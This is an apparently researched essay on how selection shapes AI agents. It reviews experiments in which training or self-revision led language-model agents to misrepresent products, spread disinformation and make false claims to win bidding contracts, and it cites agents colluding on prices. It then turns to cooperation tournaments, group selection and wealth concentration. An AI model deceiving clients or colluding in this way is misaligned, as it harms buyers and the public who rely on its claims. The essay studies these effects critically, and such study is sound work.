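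El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote before that message. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

Averaged over the two models, text feedback raised the win rate against the untrained model from 50 per cent by 3.2 percentage points in sales, 4.0 in elections and 5.0 on social media. Rejection fine-tuning raised it by 3.2, 3.3 and 4.1 points respectively. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before training, after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) and after text feedback (TFB).

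| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
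| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Every figure rose with training except the one for Llama's disinformation on social media. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 points and deception by 5.7 per cent, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0 per cent.

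Deception explains very little of that success. Text feedback added about one misleading pitch in every 300 that Llama wrote. Even if each of these had raised the chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent, they would account for less than 0.2 of the 5.9 points. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent after rejection fine-tuning, yet Qwen won almost no extra sales. The flagged claims therefore look more like a correlated trait than the cause of the models' success. Milder exaggeration may have contributed more, since it is unclear whether phrases such as "high-quality materials" count as misrepresentation.

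El and Zou had people label 20 messages for each kind of harmful content. The labels matched GPT-4o's well, though less closely for encouragement of harmful behaviour. Twenty messages are too few to rule out that GPT-4o wrongly flags one honest pitch in a hundred. Where it flags only one or two pitches in a hundred, errors at that rate could account for much of the result. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would also be useful, because fine-tuning alone might change these rates.

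El and Zou used a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. With this audience, the gains in success were as large or larger, and misrepresentation and populism still rose, by averages of 18 and 19 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), participants preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback. This closely matches the gain in simulation, so in this case the improvement was not limited to GPT-4o mini's judgments.

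### The Bidding Arena

Buyers in that experiment judged products that existed independently of the pitch, whereas agents in the Bidding Arena of *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) make claims about themselves. Two agents compete for a client's contract in each of 50 scenarios, and each agent has a private profile listing its true skills, costs and working time. In one scenario, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most 5,000 dollars. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs 6,500 dollars, so neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget.

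GPT-4o acts as the client and receives only the bidders' statements. It is instructed to consider whether a bidder promised to meet the requirements, who offers better value, and who sounds trustworthy. Another copy of GPT-4o compares every statement with the private profiles. In a sample of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with 96 per cent of the client's decisions and largely agreed about which statements were deceptive.

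After a session, an agent reviews the transcript and the result, works out why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and allowed one such revision. The table shows the models' average results when nobody told them whether they could deceive.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
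| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing a false claim | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The agents were already deceiving clients in most sessions, so revision mainly made the false claims more frequent. The jump in contracts won is hard to interpret. The starting figures match those from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal. In those contests, the first bidder never won more than 12 per cent and the second never more than 8 per cent, even though the client had to choose one of them each time.

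Ying and colleagues also tried to steer the revision towards honesty, using three models and ten scenarios. They told the agents to win by being the best option and not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation, although the agents' basic instructions still allowed misrepresentation. With this guidance, about 40 per cent of turns contained false claims, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini and Qwen after unguided revision. But Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five false claims per session, up from fewer than four. Ying and colleagues attribute this increase to honest bidders needing more elaborate rhetoric, yet they define the figure as a count of deceptive claims. The guidance reduced the share of turns containing false claims but not the number of false claims, and the agents still made them in every condition.

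Deceptive strategies also transferred better to new scenarios. When agents applied a strategy developed in one scenario to nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every contract if the guidance had encouraged deception. With honest guidance, Qwen won 67 per cent. Unlike an honest bidder, a deceptive agent can promise to meet any client's requirements, regardless of what it can actually do.

The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Testing this claim would require introducing a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones. The Bidding Arena instead tracks an agent through one revision of its own instructions.

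### What carries over to selection

Neither experiment replaces members of a population. El and Zou change models by training them, and the agents in the Bidding Arena revise themselves.

The evidence about what buyers choose also applies to the copying of agents. If a firm copied sales agents in proportion to their sales, an agent that won 56 per cent of its contests against a rival would leave about 1.28 copies for each copy of the rival. This would be true whether the agent's style came from training, self-revision or an accidental change to its prompt. If the copies also inherited a habit of misrepresentation, that habit would spread with the style as a correlated trait.

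The size and speed of the changes do not generalize. El and Zou's training changed the models' weights, and a firm that copies only prompts would not pass on a habit stored in the weights. In the Bidding Arena, selection would also have had little variation to act on, because every model lied in most sessions from the start, though some lied in more of their turns than others. These agents also knew they were competing and could see why they had lost. A market like Pilgrim and colleagues', but with bidders instead of calculators and with a neutral condition, could test whether deception spreads when agents lack this knowledge.

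### How AI buyers choose

Software may also do the buying. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which assistant agents buy for customers from agents that represent restaurants or building contractors. A buying agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

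Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order was worth twice its average price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customer's benefit was this value minus the price paid. For example, if an order cost 10 dollars on average, a customer who paid 9 dollars gained 11 dollars if it met every requirement and lost 9 dollars if it didn't.

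When the search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. With ordinary search results, going from three results to 100 reduced the total benefit in the restaurant market by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

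All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimated that this gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A firm that copied its sales agents according to the orders they won would therefore select for agents that reply quickly, which could win orders without lying even if a slower rival offered a better meal.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much sellers' claims affect models' choices. They showed a model two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price in steps of up to 26 per cent, until the model chose it only half the time. Each product appeared first equally often, because the models tended to favour the first option. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models,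 on headphones and coffee machines.

At equal prices, six of the added claims or wordings each won at least 95 per cent of the time, so they looked equally strong. But their monetary value ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent of the price. At the top of that range, a product with the added sentence could cost 121 dollars and still sell as often as the same product without it at 100 dollars. The sentences included "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", which a buyer cannot check from the product page. Buecheler and colleagues point out that such a preference is not necessarily irrational, since popularity can indicate quality, but the seller gets the same advantage whether or not the sentence is true.

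Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, also found that buying agents' choices shift predictably and substantially with persuasive cues and the attributes of the options. But the direction of a bias can change when the model is updated. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from products in the bottom row of the page to those in the top row, and market shares shifted considerably. Seller agents that had adapted to the preview's preference could have lost their advantage without changing.

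### When reputation keeps sellers honest

These experiments show what buyers reward when exaggeration has no later consequences for the seller. Real markets may punish fraud, because cheated customers can leave, warn others, demand refunds or sue, but the experiments largely leave this untested. El and Zou's simulated buyers never receive the product, the client in the Bidding Arena never sees the finished work, and Bansal and colleagues mention reviews, ratings and refunds only as possible additions to their market. El and Zou expect that real users might penalise fabrication, and Ying and colleagues accept that their arena may not capture long-term reputation.

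The model above suggests that the reply holds only if customers can recognise bad work once they have it. A client will notice that a website is late, but may never learn that an invoice agent missed an overcharge. In such cases the client can check claims before hiring, for example by giving each bidder a sample of invoices with known errors. If such checks eliminate more than a third of the exaggerators' bids, the exaggerators' new customers fall from 60 to below the honest agent's 40, which gives honesty the advantage even if nobody buys twice.

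The punishment must also apply to whatever the firm copies. If customers avoid an agent by name, its owner can run the same prompt under a new name, and the exaggeration continues. A penalty then can't cost the owner more than starting again under a new name. If that costs as much as the profit on one contract, R cannot exceed 1, and buyers must catch a third of all exaggerations, however harsh their reviews are.

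Exaggerating agents can also spread before customers notice bad work. Suppose customers take a month to notice, and the firm copies agents every week in proportion to contracts won. If each exaggerator wins 1.5 times as many contracts as each honest agent, the ratio of exaggerators to honest agents grows about fivefold before the first complaint arrives. Copying agents in proportion to contracts that customers have accepted after delivery would avoid this, but selection would be slower.

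AI buyers could make reputation a stronger deterrent to exaggeration. A service that buys for thousands of customers could pool their complaints, so that a seller caught exaggerating once would lose 50 contracts. Catching 0.7 per cent of exaggerations would then be enough to make honesty more profitable, though a newcomer without a record might struggle to win its first contract. The service would have to rely on its own records of completed work, because sellers could exaggerate their reputations too if its agents believed unsupported claims, such as having 10,000 customers.

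The law can also increase the penalty for deception, but only if somebody detects it and brings a case. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and El and Zou suggest that the invented silicone claim could violate it.

All these remedies assume that the person who chooses is the one harmed by a false claim. That is usually true of a customer with a faulty product, but less often true in elections or on social media, where, as El and Zou note, the public is typically harmed. A reader who enjoys and shares an invented story may never have a reason to stop following the agent that wrote it.

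## Success that depends on the other agents, and rewards for groups

In the arithmetic market, a correct answer was worth the same whatever the other nineteen agents did. When agents negotiate, draw on a shared resource or work in a team, how well each one does depends partly on the others. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that a type's fitness changes with how common it and the other types are. A firm that tests one new agent among its existing ones learns how the agent does while it is rare, which may be a poor guide to how it will do after the firm has made fifty copies.

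The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose agents meet at random and a share x of them cooperates. Cooperators then average 3x points and defectors 1 + 4x. When 90 per cent cooperate, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 4.6. When 10 per cent cooperate, the averages are 0.3 and 1.4. Defectors score higher whatever the mix, so selection removes the cooperators, and the defectors' own payoff falls from nearly 5 to 1 as they take over. This could not happen with the constant growth rates used earlier, because selection can then only raise the population's average fitness.

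### Strategies that rare alternatives cannot displace

In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, the idea that Ying and colleagues applied to deceptive bidders. Write E(A, B) for the payoff of strategy A against strategy B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, either

E(S, S) > E(M, S)

or

E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

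The first condition takes priority because almost every opponent uses S while M is rare. If S and M do equally well against S, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with M. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection passes the test because, against a defector, another defector gets 1 and a cooperator gets 0.

The result changes when agents play each other repeatedly. Suppose a match has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts ten rounds on average. The strategy called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move.

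| Average total payoff | Against tit for tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 |

Each strategy is now the better reply to itself, so neither can displace the other when it starts out rare. Tit for tat starts to gain once it makes up more than one seventeenth of the population. But tit for tat isn't quite evolutionarily stable, because an agent that always cooperates also scores 30 against it and 30 against its own kind, so both conditions for stability end in a tie. Such agents can become common by drift, and defectors can then exploit them.

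Tit for tat also succeeds only if matches last long enough. If a match has probability p of ending after each round, two agents playing tit for tat earn 3/p each on average. A constant defector who meets one of them earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which averages 4 + 1/p per match. Tit for tat does better only when p is below one half.

### What happens when exploiters run out of victims

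In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes a tournament in which 63 computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. He then simulated an "ecological" version, in which each program's share of the next generation depended on its current share and its average score against the current mix of programs. No program changed and no new ones appeared.

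Of the fifteen highest-scoring programs, only Harrington ever defected first. It exploited programs that tolerated this, and it grew for about 200 generations. By then the programs it exploited were disappearing. By generation 1,000 Harrington had nearly disappeared too, while tit for tat was the most common program and still growing the fastest.

Three strategies are enough to reproduce the pattern. In the table, agents play the same ten-round matches and are copied in proportion to their payoffs, and the population starts with many unconditional cooperators.

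| Generation | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 43% | 28% | 29% | 2.4 |
| 12 | 14% | 51% | 35% | 1.7 |
| 17 | 8% | 27% | 65% | 2.2 |
| 24 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 3.0 |

The defectors' success at generation 12 could not last, because their score depended on the unconditional cooperators, whose numbers they were reducing. In the same figures, the 9 per cent who always cooperate are no longer at any real disadvantage, which leads to a later problem.

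### Generosity across ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether cooperation could build up among language-model agents that never meet twice. In their donor game, twelve agents start with ten units each. In each of twelve rounds, one member of each pair decides how much to give up, and the other receives double that amount. Giving can benefit a donor only if later donors favour the generous, so each donor learns what its recipient gave in the previous round and to whom, what that partner had given in the round before, and so on up to three steps back. The game runs for ten generations. The six richest agents in each generation survive into the next, joined by six new agents that write their own strategies after reading the survivors'.

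Three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed substantial cooperation. Donations shrank in all five runs with GPT-4o, although the change was tiny in absolute terms. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then collapsed. The models date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The longer record mattered because an agent that refuses to give to a miser looks like a miser itself, unless others can see whom it refused. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to a single step, Claude's cooperation increased less and Gemini's gains disappeared. As in the prisoner's dilemma, agents that give to everybody do as well as those that refuse misers while everyone is generous, but they never punish a miser, so their spread lets misers spread again.

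In another version, a donor could punish a recipient by spending some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The Claude populations became richer, even though their agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14 per cent and made themselves much poorer.

Selection is only one of three possible reasons for Claude's success. Another is that its agents may have started out more generous. The three successful runs opened with average donations of 50, 53 and 54 per cent, and the two failed runs with 44 and 47. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a certain level of initial generosity to succeed. These results fit that suggestion, but even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the three successful runs were also the three that started out most generous.

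The rewriting step may also have contributed to the result. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Selection seems to have played some part too. In the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than discarded agents by a growing margin in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But nobody ran a version that kept six agents at random, a neutral condition like the one Pilgrim and colleagues added to their market partly for this reason. Since the rules were the same for all three models, the experiment shows that their habits differ, but it does not show how much selection added.

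### Tournaments without rewriting

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) avoided the problem by copying agents exactly. In their main tournaments, two language models and ten classic programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, starting with two copies of each. After each of five phases, each strategy's number of copies changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average. The language models were given the chance that a match would end after each round. The table gives the final numbers for the newer pair of models.

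| Agent | Start | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A program that infers its opponent's strategy | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit for tat, which defects first | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Seven other programs | 14 | 9 | 14 | 0 |

Matches with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round are too short for tit for tat to resist defection, since the limit calculated above is 50 per cent. Gemini cut its cooperation to 2 per cent and took over two thirds of the population. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96 per cent of the time and had disappeared by the third phase. Unlike Harrington, Gemini survived after the strategies it exploited had disappeared, because no reciprocating strategy could do better in such short matches.

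Over the whole tournament, the two models' average scores per move were nearly equal, at 2.21 and 2.17. Gemini presumably earned much less in the later phases, when it mostly met other defectors, but GPT-4o mini didn't play in those phases. The averages therefore don't show that one model displaced the other.

The tournaments had no mutation. The models' habits produced the differences in play, and selection turned these into differences in the number of copies of each strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so luck may have influenced the less dramatic results. The lack of change at 25 per cent is also weak evidence, because they rounded to whole agents, and a strategy with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third copy.

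The same models behaved differently against different opponents. In another tournament, Gemini and GPT-4o mini played against Claude 3 Haiku, the inferring program and an agent that chose at random. Gemini cooperated in 92.5 per cent of its moves, its highest rate in any tournament. It grew from four copies to six, while GPT-4o mini fell from four to three.

### The prisoner's dilemma with models from 2025 and 2026

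In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated a 2025 benchmark with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. The four models and three prompt styles gave twelve sets of strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar used the match results to simulate a population of twelve agents with the Moran process. At each step, one agent is copied, with a probability that depends on its payoff, and the copy replaces another agent picked at random. The simulation ends when only one attitude is left.

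This method has a built-in neutral baseline. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over the population would equal its starting share, so an attitude held by four of twelve agents would take over in a third of the runs.

| Starting population | Aggressive wins expected by chance | Aggressive wins across the twelve sets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, no errors | 33% | 2–27% |
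| Equal numbers, 10% of moves flipped | 33% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive, no errors | 67% | 12–65% |
| Two thirds aggressive, 10% of moves flipped | 67% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggression in nearly every case, and when all three attitudes started equal, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve sets. Errors removed much of this advantage. When an error flips a partner's cooperative move, an agent that retaliates punishes a defection the partner didn't intend, and two such agents can go on punishing each other.

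How well each attitude could do depended on the models' habits. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs hardly ever cooperated, even with each other, and earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. Compared with the plainest prompt, asking a model to criticise and improve its own strategies narrowed this gap for all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the aggressive programs' payoff rose from 61 to 91 per cent of the cooperative programs', and aggressive wins in equal, error-free populations rose from 2 to 23 per cent. An engineer trying to improve strategies could therefore unintentionally make aggression more viable. Zúñiga Bolívar used only one batch of strategies for each model and prompt, so the models might have ranked differently with a second batch.

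### Agents that can check or bind each other

Agents can also cooperate by inspecting each other before they act. For example, a program can cooperate if the other agent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program earn 3 points each in a single round. If the owner of one copy replaces it with a program that always defects, the other copy defects too because the code no longer matches, and both get 1. Neither owner can gain by changing only their own program, so game theorists call the pair a program equilibrium.

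In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play games under one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or maximise it with deception where that helps. In each of ten successive games, agents could see the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own, and each running program received its opponent's current code.

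The researchers then put the average payoffs for each pairing into the replicator equation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable, so the winner depended on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and each can take the other's coins, plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture.

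Selection in this study is calculated from measured payoffs, without any actual copying or mutation. The payoffs come from the instructions and how Kimi K2 interpreted them. The model's habits seem to have mattered more than access to opponents' code, because the programs examined that code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple rules similar to tit for tat, which need only a record of past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that such rules are harder to write for the Coin Game.

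Contracts can make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma that gives each agent 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. If the agents agree that a lone defector must give the other agent 2 points, the defector's 3 becomes 1 and the cooperator's 0 becomes 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. Agents can also be allowed to hand over their decision to a mediator, which publicly commits to cooperate for both if both hand over, and to defect for an agent if only that agent does. An agent that hands over its decision never does worse than if it had defected, and it scores one point more when the other agent also hands over.

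All six models in that study consistently defected in single-round games without such arrangements. Contracts and mediators were the most effective at producing cooperation. Repetition worked much less well when agents kept changing partners. When Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to the payoffs, selection increased cooperation under these arrangements, so whether selection spreads defection or cooperation can depend on the rules of the game. Mutation again cannot explain the result. The models' reasoning helps to explain it, since they mostly said they cooperated out of self-interest.

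### Five hundred users and a shared resource

Agents in larger, anonymous groups have fewer ways to respond to a defector. In a pair, an agent can retaliate against its partner, but in a group of 64, an agent that stops contributing hurts the other cooperators as much as the free riders. Willis and colleagues give the example of many assistants sharing an online service that slows down for everyone when too many of them use it heavily.

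In the simulation, 512 users each chose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. The models had already written 512 strategies for each instruction and game. Users then copied more successful peers under the Fermi rule for 2,000 generations. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third game, agents harvest a resource that regrows only if enough of it remains. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0 per cent at the worst possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the best.

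| Game | Users choosing the group instruction, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Mutation in this model switched a user's instruction at random in either direction, so without selection the share of users with the group instruction would average 50 per cent. Its decline in large groups must therefore be due to selection. Even in groups of four, the share stayed above 50 per cent only in the shared-resource game.

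The models' tendencies explain part of the welfare figures. In the shared-resource game with four players, 84 per cent of users ended up with Gemini, split almost equally between the two instructions. Gemini's strategies managed the resource well in small groups even when every user asked for selfishness, but did badly in groups of 64 even when every user asked for unselfishness.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zúñiga Bolívar, who found that selection mostly favours cooperation. He leaves open whether the method of selection or the size of the population is responsible. The size of the groups playing together is probably at least as important. His agents met in pairs for 1,000 rounds, while the agents here played 20 rounds in groups where no agent could tell who had defected. The outcome was already much worse in groups of 64 than in groups of four.

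Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped the group instruction persist in small groups. Some groups of four consist entirely of cooperative agents and do very well, which could compensate for the cooperators' losses in mixed groups. Whether this explanation is right depends on the combined effect of selection within and between groups.

### Losing in every group and gaining overall

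A hypothetical population has two groups of ten agents, one with nine cooperators and the other with one. Each agent's payoff is 1, plus 5 times the share of its group that cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Agents leave copies in proportion to their payoffs.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
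| Payoff of a cooperator | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Payoff of a defector | 5.5 | 1.5 | |
| Copies of cooperators | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Copies of defectors | 5.5 | 13.5 | 19 |
| Cooperators afterwards | 88% | 4% | 68% |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises from 50 to 68 per cent overall, because the group with many cooperators produces more than three times as many copies as the other.

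The Price equation can separate the two effects. For groups of equal size and faithful copying,

change in average z = Cov(group fitness, group average of z)/W + average over groups of Cov(w, z within the group)/W

Here z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and W, the mean fitness of all the agents, is 3. The groups' mean fitnesses are 4.6 and 1.4, which gives a covariance between groups of 0.64 and a gain of 0.64/3, or 21.3 percentage points. The covariance within each group is −0.09, which gives a loss of 0.09/3, or 3 points. Together they produce the rise of 18.3 points.

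This gain does not last if the groups stay as they are. The first group soon makes up nearly the whole population, and the share of defectors within it keeps rising. The overall share of cooperators peaks at about 82 per cent in the third round, falls below half in the tenth and below a tenth in the fourteenth. Cooperation can keep growing only if groups that differ from each other keep forming.

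For payoffs of this kind, cooperators gain overall only if the share of the trait's variance that lies between groups exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. In the example, that share is 64 per cent and the threshold is 20 per cent. If the twenty agents were reshuffled at random, the share would be small. In a large population divided at random into groups of ten, it is 10 per cent on average, so cooperators lose.

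The same calculation casts some doubt on the explanation for the 512 users. In their public goods game, a contributor gives up one unit and the group shares two, so half the variance would have to lie between groups for agents that always contribute to keep their share. Random groups of four provide about a quarter, so these agents would lose share even in groups that small. Reciprocity seems a better explanation, since many of the strategies written under the group instruction contribute only while enough others do. The incentive to free-ride is also weaker in small groups, because a contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of four but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. When Willis and colleagues had each user play 16 games per generation instead of four, which averages out lucky groupings, the share of users with the group instruction barely changed.

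### Breeding hens by the cage

A breeder can remove the loss within groups by selecting whole groups. In the two-group example, suppose a firm copies each team as a unit, in proportion to its total payoff and without changing its composition. Cooperators then rise to 71 per cent instead of 68, because defectors can no longer gain at their teammates' expense.

William Muir (1996) applied group selection to laying hens in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*. Hens kept together often injure or kill one another by pecking. A breeder who selects the best layer in each cage may be choosing a hen that did well partly by bullying the rest. Muir instead housed each family of hens, the daughters of one cock, together in a cage and selected or rejected the whole family.

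| | Second generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per surviving hen per 100 days | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the fourth generation, mortality in the shared cages was about the same as among unselected hens kept one to a cage, which was 9.1 per cent. Most of the increase in eggs came from longer survival, since the hens lived about twice as long on average but laid only about a third more eggs per day.

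Muir kept no unselected line in shared cages, so a change in conditions between generations could have contributed to the fall in mortality, though the fall is so large that such a change is unlikely to explain most of it. Besides rewarding groups, the design put sisters and half-sisters together in every cage, so cages differed from one another much more than random groups would have. The formula above shows why this matters.

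A firm can go further than Muir and fill each team with copies of a single prompt. All the variance then lies between teams, so the firm is testing how well each prompt works alongside copies of itself. This would reveal whether an invoice agent looks efficient only because it leaves difficult cases to other agents, but not how it treats agents with different prompts, such as those of another company.

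### What group rewards cost

Free riders in successful teams benefit from their teammates' work. In the two-group example, the single defector in the better team leaves 4.6 copies under whole-team selection, 53 per cent more than the population average of 3. It would leave 5.5 if the firm copied agents individually, but under whole-team selection the firm can only get rid of it if a team without a defector does better than its team.

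Agents that adapt to their rewards have a further reason to free-ride. In the example, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and gets back only 0.5, while the other nine members share the remaining 4.5.

Team scores also carry less information about individual agents. Suppose agents differ in skill, do not affect one another, and the firm can measure each one's skill exactly. If it keeps the best ten of 100 agents, their skill averages about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If it divides them at random into ten teams and keeps the best team, the average is only about 0.5, because good and bad agents largely cancel out within a team. Group rewards therefore make sense when agents strongly affect one another, as Muir's hens did, but lose most of the possible improvement when those effects are small.

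Finally, selection between groups rewards agents that harm other groups. Suppose two teams each average 3 points, and one gives up 0.2 points per agent to cut the other's average by 1. It then averages 2.8 points against the other's 2, so its share of the next round's copies rises from 50 to 58 per cent, although the teams together produce 20 per cent less. A firm could reduce this incentive by comparing each team with a fixed standard instead of its rivals.

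Cooperation within a group can also harm people outside it. Vallinder and Hughes warn that nobody would want agents of competing firms to cooperate in raising prices. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tian in which two market agents coordinated their prices, using guidance from a language model that optimised their strategies. A firm that copied such agents according to their joint profit would be selecting for collusion.

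## How resources gather in few agents

A few agents can come to hold most of a population's money, computing time or work without colluding to fix prices. This growth in their share is called accumulation, and it has three main causes. Skilled agents earn more and reinvest it, so their shares grow as the replicator equation describes. Luck makes some agents earn more than others of equal skill, and reinvestment compounds the difference. Resources can also lead to further success. For instance, a rich agent can pay for a better model and then grow faster than an equally well-designed agent that can't afford one.

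The agents' balances alone do not show whether the rich agents gained their resources through skill or through some other cause. A firm needs to know, because only skill gives it a reason to prefer those agents to others if all had the same budget.

### How far luck alone can go

Suppose every agent in a large population is equally good and reinvests everything it earns. Each round, the logarithm of an agent's wealth changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. Apart from any growth that all agents share, most rounds therefore multiply an agent's wealth by a factor between about 0.8 and 1.2. After n rounds, the logarithm of wealth varies across agents with a standard deviation of s = 0.2 × √n, and wealth follows what statisticians call a lognormal distribution. For this distribution,

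share of the richest 1 per cent = Φ(s − 2.326)

Gini coefficient = 2 × Φ(s/√2) − 1

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and the variable exceeds 2.326 1 per cent of the time. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all agents hold the same amount to nearly 1 when one agent holds everything.

| Rounds | s | Share of the richest 1% | Gini coefficient |
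|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 25 | 1 | 9% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2 | 37% | 0.84 |
| 400 | 4 | 95% | above 0.99 |

After 100 rounds, the median agent has 14 per cent of the average wealth, and an agent needs more than 100 times the median to be among the richest 1 per cent. Yet the richest agents have the same expected growth in the next round as everyone else. The calculation assumes that each agent's returns are independent of the others'. If all the agents held the same investments, they would gain and lose together, and their shares of the total wealth would not change.

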